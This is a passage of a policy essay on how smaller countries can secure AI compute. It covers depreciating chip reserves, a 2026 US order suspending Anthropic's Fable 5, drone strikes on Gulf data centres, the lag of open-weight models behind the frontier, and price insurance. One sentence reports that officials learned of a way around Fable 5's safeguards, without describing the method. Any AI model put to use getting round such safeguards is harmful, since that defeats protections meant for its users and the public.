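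Needs can grow too. If each year the ministry read twice as many X-rays and the compute needed per X-ray fell by two-thirds, it would use about 148,000 GPU-hours after three years. That is still less than a third of its original use, but switching to a larger model could easily cancel the saving.

For some uses of compute, how much a state or firm needs depends on how much others have. Pilz and colleagues point out that many tasks have a performance ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing, and latecomers can catch up. Reading X-rays probably has a ceiling as well. But where AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading or lawsuits, even a small lead can bring large rewards. A ministry defending its network against attackers who use newer models is in the same position, and a fixed number of GPU-hours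 would protect it less each year.

### Ageing chips and unused hours

A stockpile of chips loses value from the day it arrives, unlike the uranium in Kazakhstan's fuel bank. The H100 went on sale in 2022. By January 2026 it accounted for less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the newer B300 accounted for most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

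Suppose an international body bought 1,000 H100s for $30 million and kept them in reserve. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same capacity would cost $15 million after two years, so the reserve would lose about $7.5 million in value a year. Leaving the chips idle would cost even more, because unused GPU-hours cannot be stored. The chips could supply 8.8 million GPU-hours a year, worth about $26 million at $3 an hour before electricity and staff.

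A compute reserve therefore makes more sense as a right to take over machines that are already in use. The body running the reserve could rent its chips to companies at a discount, on condition that they give them up within a day if a country needs emergency capacity. The rent would help pay for newer chips. As with leased orbital slots, however, the body would need to be able to reclaim the chips easily, and companies would most want to keep them during a shortage.

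Old chips are still useful because they perform the same calculations as before, and this year's rise in the price of a GPU-hour suggests that customers will pay for whatever chips are available. A ministry with a fixed task could keep its H100s until they broke or their electricity cost more than their work was worth. Ageing matters much more to a developer trying to keep up with the frontier.

### Losing rented access overnight

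A country can rent computing time from another continent, which it can't do with river water. This lets a poor country use a data centre without building one, but the supplier or its government can end access within hours.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

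The government cited national security. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Until then, American export controls had mainly covered chips and other hardware (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*).

The government lifted the order 18 days later, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on rules for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch".

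A nuclear power plant whose supplier stops deliveries can run until its next refuelling, which gives its owner time to find another supplier. Fable 5's customers had no such time. A contract with Anthropic that promised three months' notice would not have helped them, because the company had to obey its government. The government itself would have to promise notice to protect foreign users from this kind of cut-off. It would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, so a hospital would still need a second model that its staff had already tested.

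War can also cut off access. In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Fortune (2026) reports that the attacks disrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon expected the physical damage to prolong recovery.

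Stauffacher writes that the outages spread to neighbouring states that had no part in the fighting, and concludes that dependence on foreign cloud services exposes civilians to other people's wars. The paper dates the strikes to June, three months later than news reports do, so its details may be unreliable. But the general point is sound, and it applies to domestic data centres too. A ministry in Abu Dhabi that kept everything in a local data centre would have been no safer than the centre's foreign customers.

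The best protection against losing access to compute is to keep copies of software and data in several places. Unlike a farmer who depends on a river, a user who has prepared can move to machines in another country in a few hours. Spreading the machines across sites protects against drone attacks but not against a US government order, which could cover every site that an American company runs.

### Copies that nobody can recall

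Model weights differ even more from physical resources, because nobody can recall a file that others have copied. Published methods are just as hard to control. Sastry and colleagues mention the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

A supplier can't use model weights as leverage after handing them over, so they suit a recipient that worries about being cut off. For the same reason, they work poorly as a reward in a treaty that depends on continued good behaviour.

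### Open-weight models in place of a guarantee

If anyone can download a good model for free, smaller actors may not need guaranteed access to the best closed models. That depends partly on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones, which researchers measure in different ways. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index to compare the best open-weight and closed models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, eight of which have secret questions. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi assesses a larger Chinese model that Moonshot announced in July 2026.

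| Source | What it covers | Months behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Zvi | Kimi K3 | At least 4, most likely 6 |

The gap is larger on private tests, which suggests that some open-weight models do better on familiar questions than in ordinary use. Zvi suspects this is true of Kimi K3. The gap also varies by skill. Kimi K3 beat the leading American models on some website-building tests, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the best models at cyber tasks.

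A lag of four to ten months is short by the standards of international aid. The American quotas aimed to keep operators from most countries about a year behind the frontier, so a user who downloads the best open-weight model may be closer to the frontier than those operators would have been. A few months matter a good deal to a bank under attack from someone with a newer model, but hardly at all for reading X-rays or translating leaflets.

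A buyer can get the file for free but must pay for the hardware to run it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. If the model is compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, its weights take up 1,400 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 18 chips. Servers usually contain eight H100s, so a buyer would need three servers, or 24 chips. At the prices assumed earlier, these would cost $720,000 to buy or about $630,000 a year to rent. The health ministry's 57 chips could hold two copies of the model.

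Smaller models need much less compute. In 2025 the best open-weight models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A clinic could run one offline on an ordinary desktop computer with a good card. But one card can serve only a few people at a time, so a national service would still need many chips.

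A country without its own hardware still benefits from open weights, because any cloud company may run the model. If one host raises its prices or leaves, the customer can move the same model to another host. With a closed model, the customer can switch only to hosts the developer has approved.

The greatest weakness of this substitute is that no developer has to release its next model. In July, Counterpoint Research (2026) found that no Western open-weight model matched the capability of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, both Chinese models. Smaller actors that want the best free models therefore depend on a few companies in one country.

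Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in DigiChina's *Forum* that those companies might stop giving their models away, because rising training costs make selling access more attractive and more capable models are riskier to release. Chinese developers also have much less money to spend on compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

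The Chinese government's intentions are unclear. President Xi renewed his support for open-source AI in July 2026, and Schaefer sees a chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. But that same month, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the heads of Chinese AI companies said they had faced no government pressure to close their models. DeepSeek intends to keep releasing weights. Alibaba has kept some models closed, which the company heads called a business decision.

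If developers stopped releasing open-weight models, users would keep the ones they had already downloaded, but those models would fall a month further behind the frontier every month. A six-month lag would become 30 months after two years. That might not matter to a ministry that uses a model to read X-rays. But open weights meet only two of the four conditions for a guarantee. Everyone may have a copy, and they get the whole model, but no one is obliged to supply a newer one and there is no remedy if the releases end.

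Governments could reduce that risk by paying for open models, as Switzerland did with Apertus. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. At the speed assumed earlier, that training run would take about 4 million H100-hours and cost $12 million, or 0.4% of the UN's proposed $3 billion fund. The true cost would be far higher, because developers also pay for staff, data and many failed experiments. Even so, a group of middle-income countries could probably afford to commission a useful model every year or two, though not a frontier model.

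### Whether markets will spread access unaided

Some people think that guarantees are unnecessary because companies will spread AI anyway. Dennis and colleagues take this argument seriously because many developing countries are attractive markets, with growing populations and rising incomes, and because software spreads more easily than physical technology.

Few aid programmes could match a ninefold yearly fall in the cost of a service. Competition has since strengthened the argument. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it charged 40% less than Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.8, which Kimi K3 beat in one widely used ranking. In Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued that American companies would have little reason to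 lobby against open-weight models if they didn't see them as a serious threat.

But competition doesn't prevent shortages. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an informal estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the world's capacity to produce tokens, the pieces of text that models generate, is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. If supply matched demand at the start of a year and these rates held, suppliers could meet only 30–40% of demand at the old price by the end of the year. Prices would then rise until some customers stopped buying, usually the poorest first.

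The price of matching last year's best model may keep falling even as the price of a GPU-hour rises, because better methods get more out of each hour. A ministry that wants a fixed level of service benefits from the falling price, but a university that wants to train its own models has to bid for GPU-hours against companies whose budgets triple or quadruple every year.

Markets also cannot supply customers whom a government has barred from buying, even when there are willing buyers all over the world and a willing seller, as there were for Fable 5 on 12 June. Cheaper AI also does not reach people without electricity or an internet connection.

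Markets and guarantees could still work together if the guarantee were a form of insurance. A fund could promise the health ministry that a year of X-ray readings would never cost it more than $1.5 million. If the cost fell to $500,000, as believers in the market would expect, the fund would pay nothing. If a shortage doubled the cost to $3 million, the fund would pay the extra $1.5 million. An AI company that is confident its prices will keep falling should be willing to charge little for the same promise.
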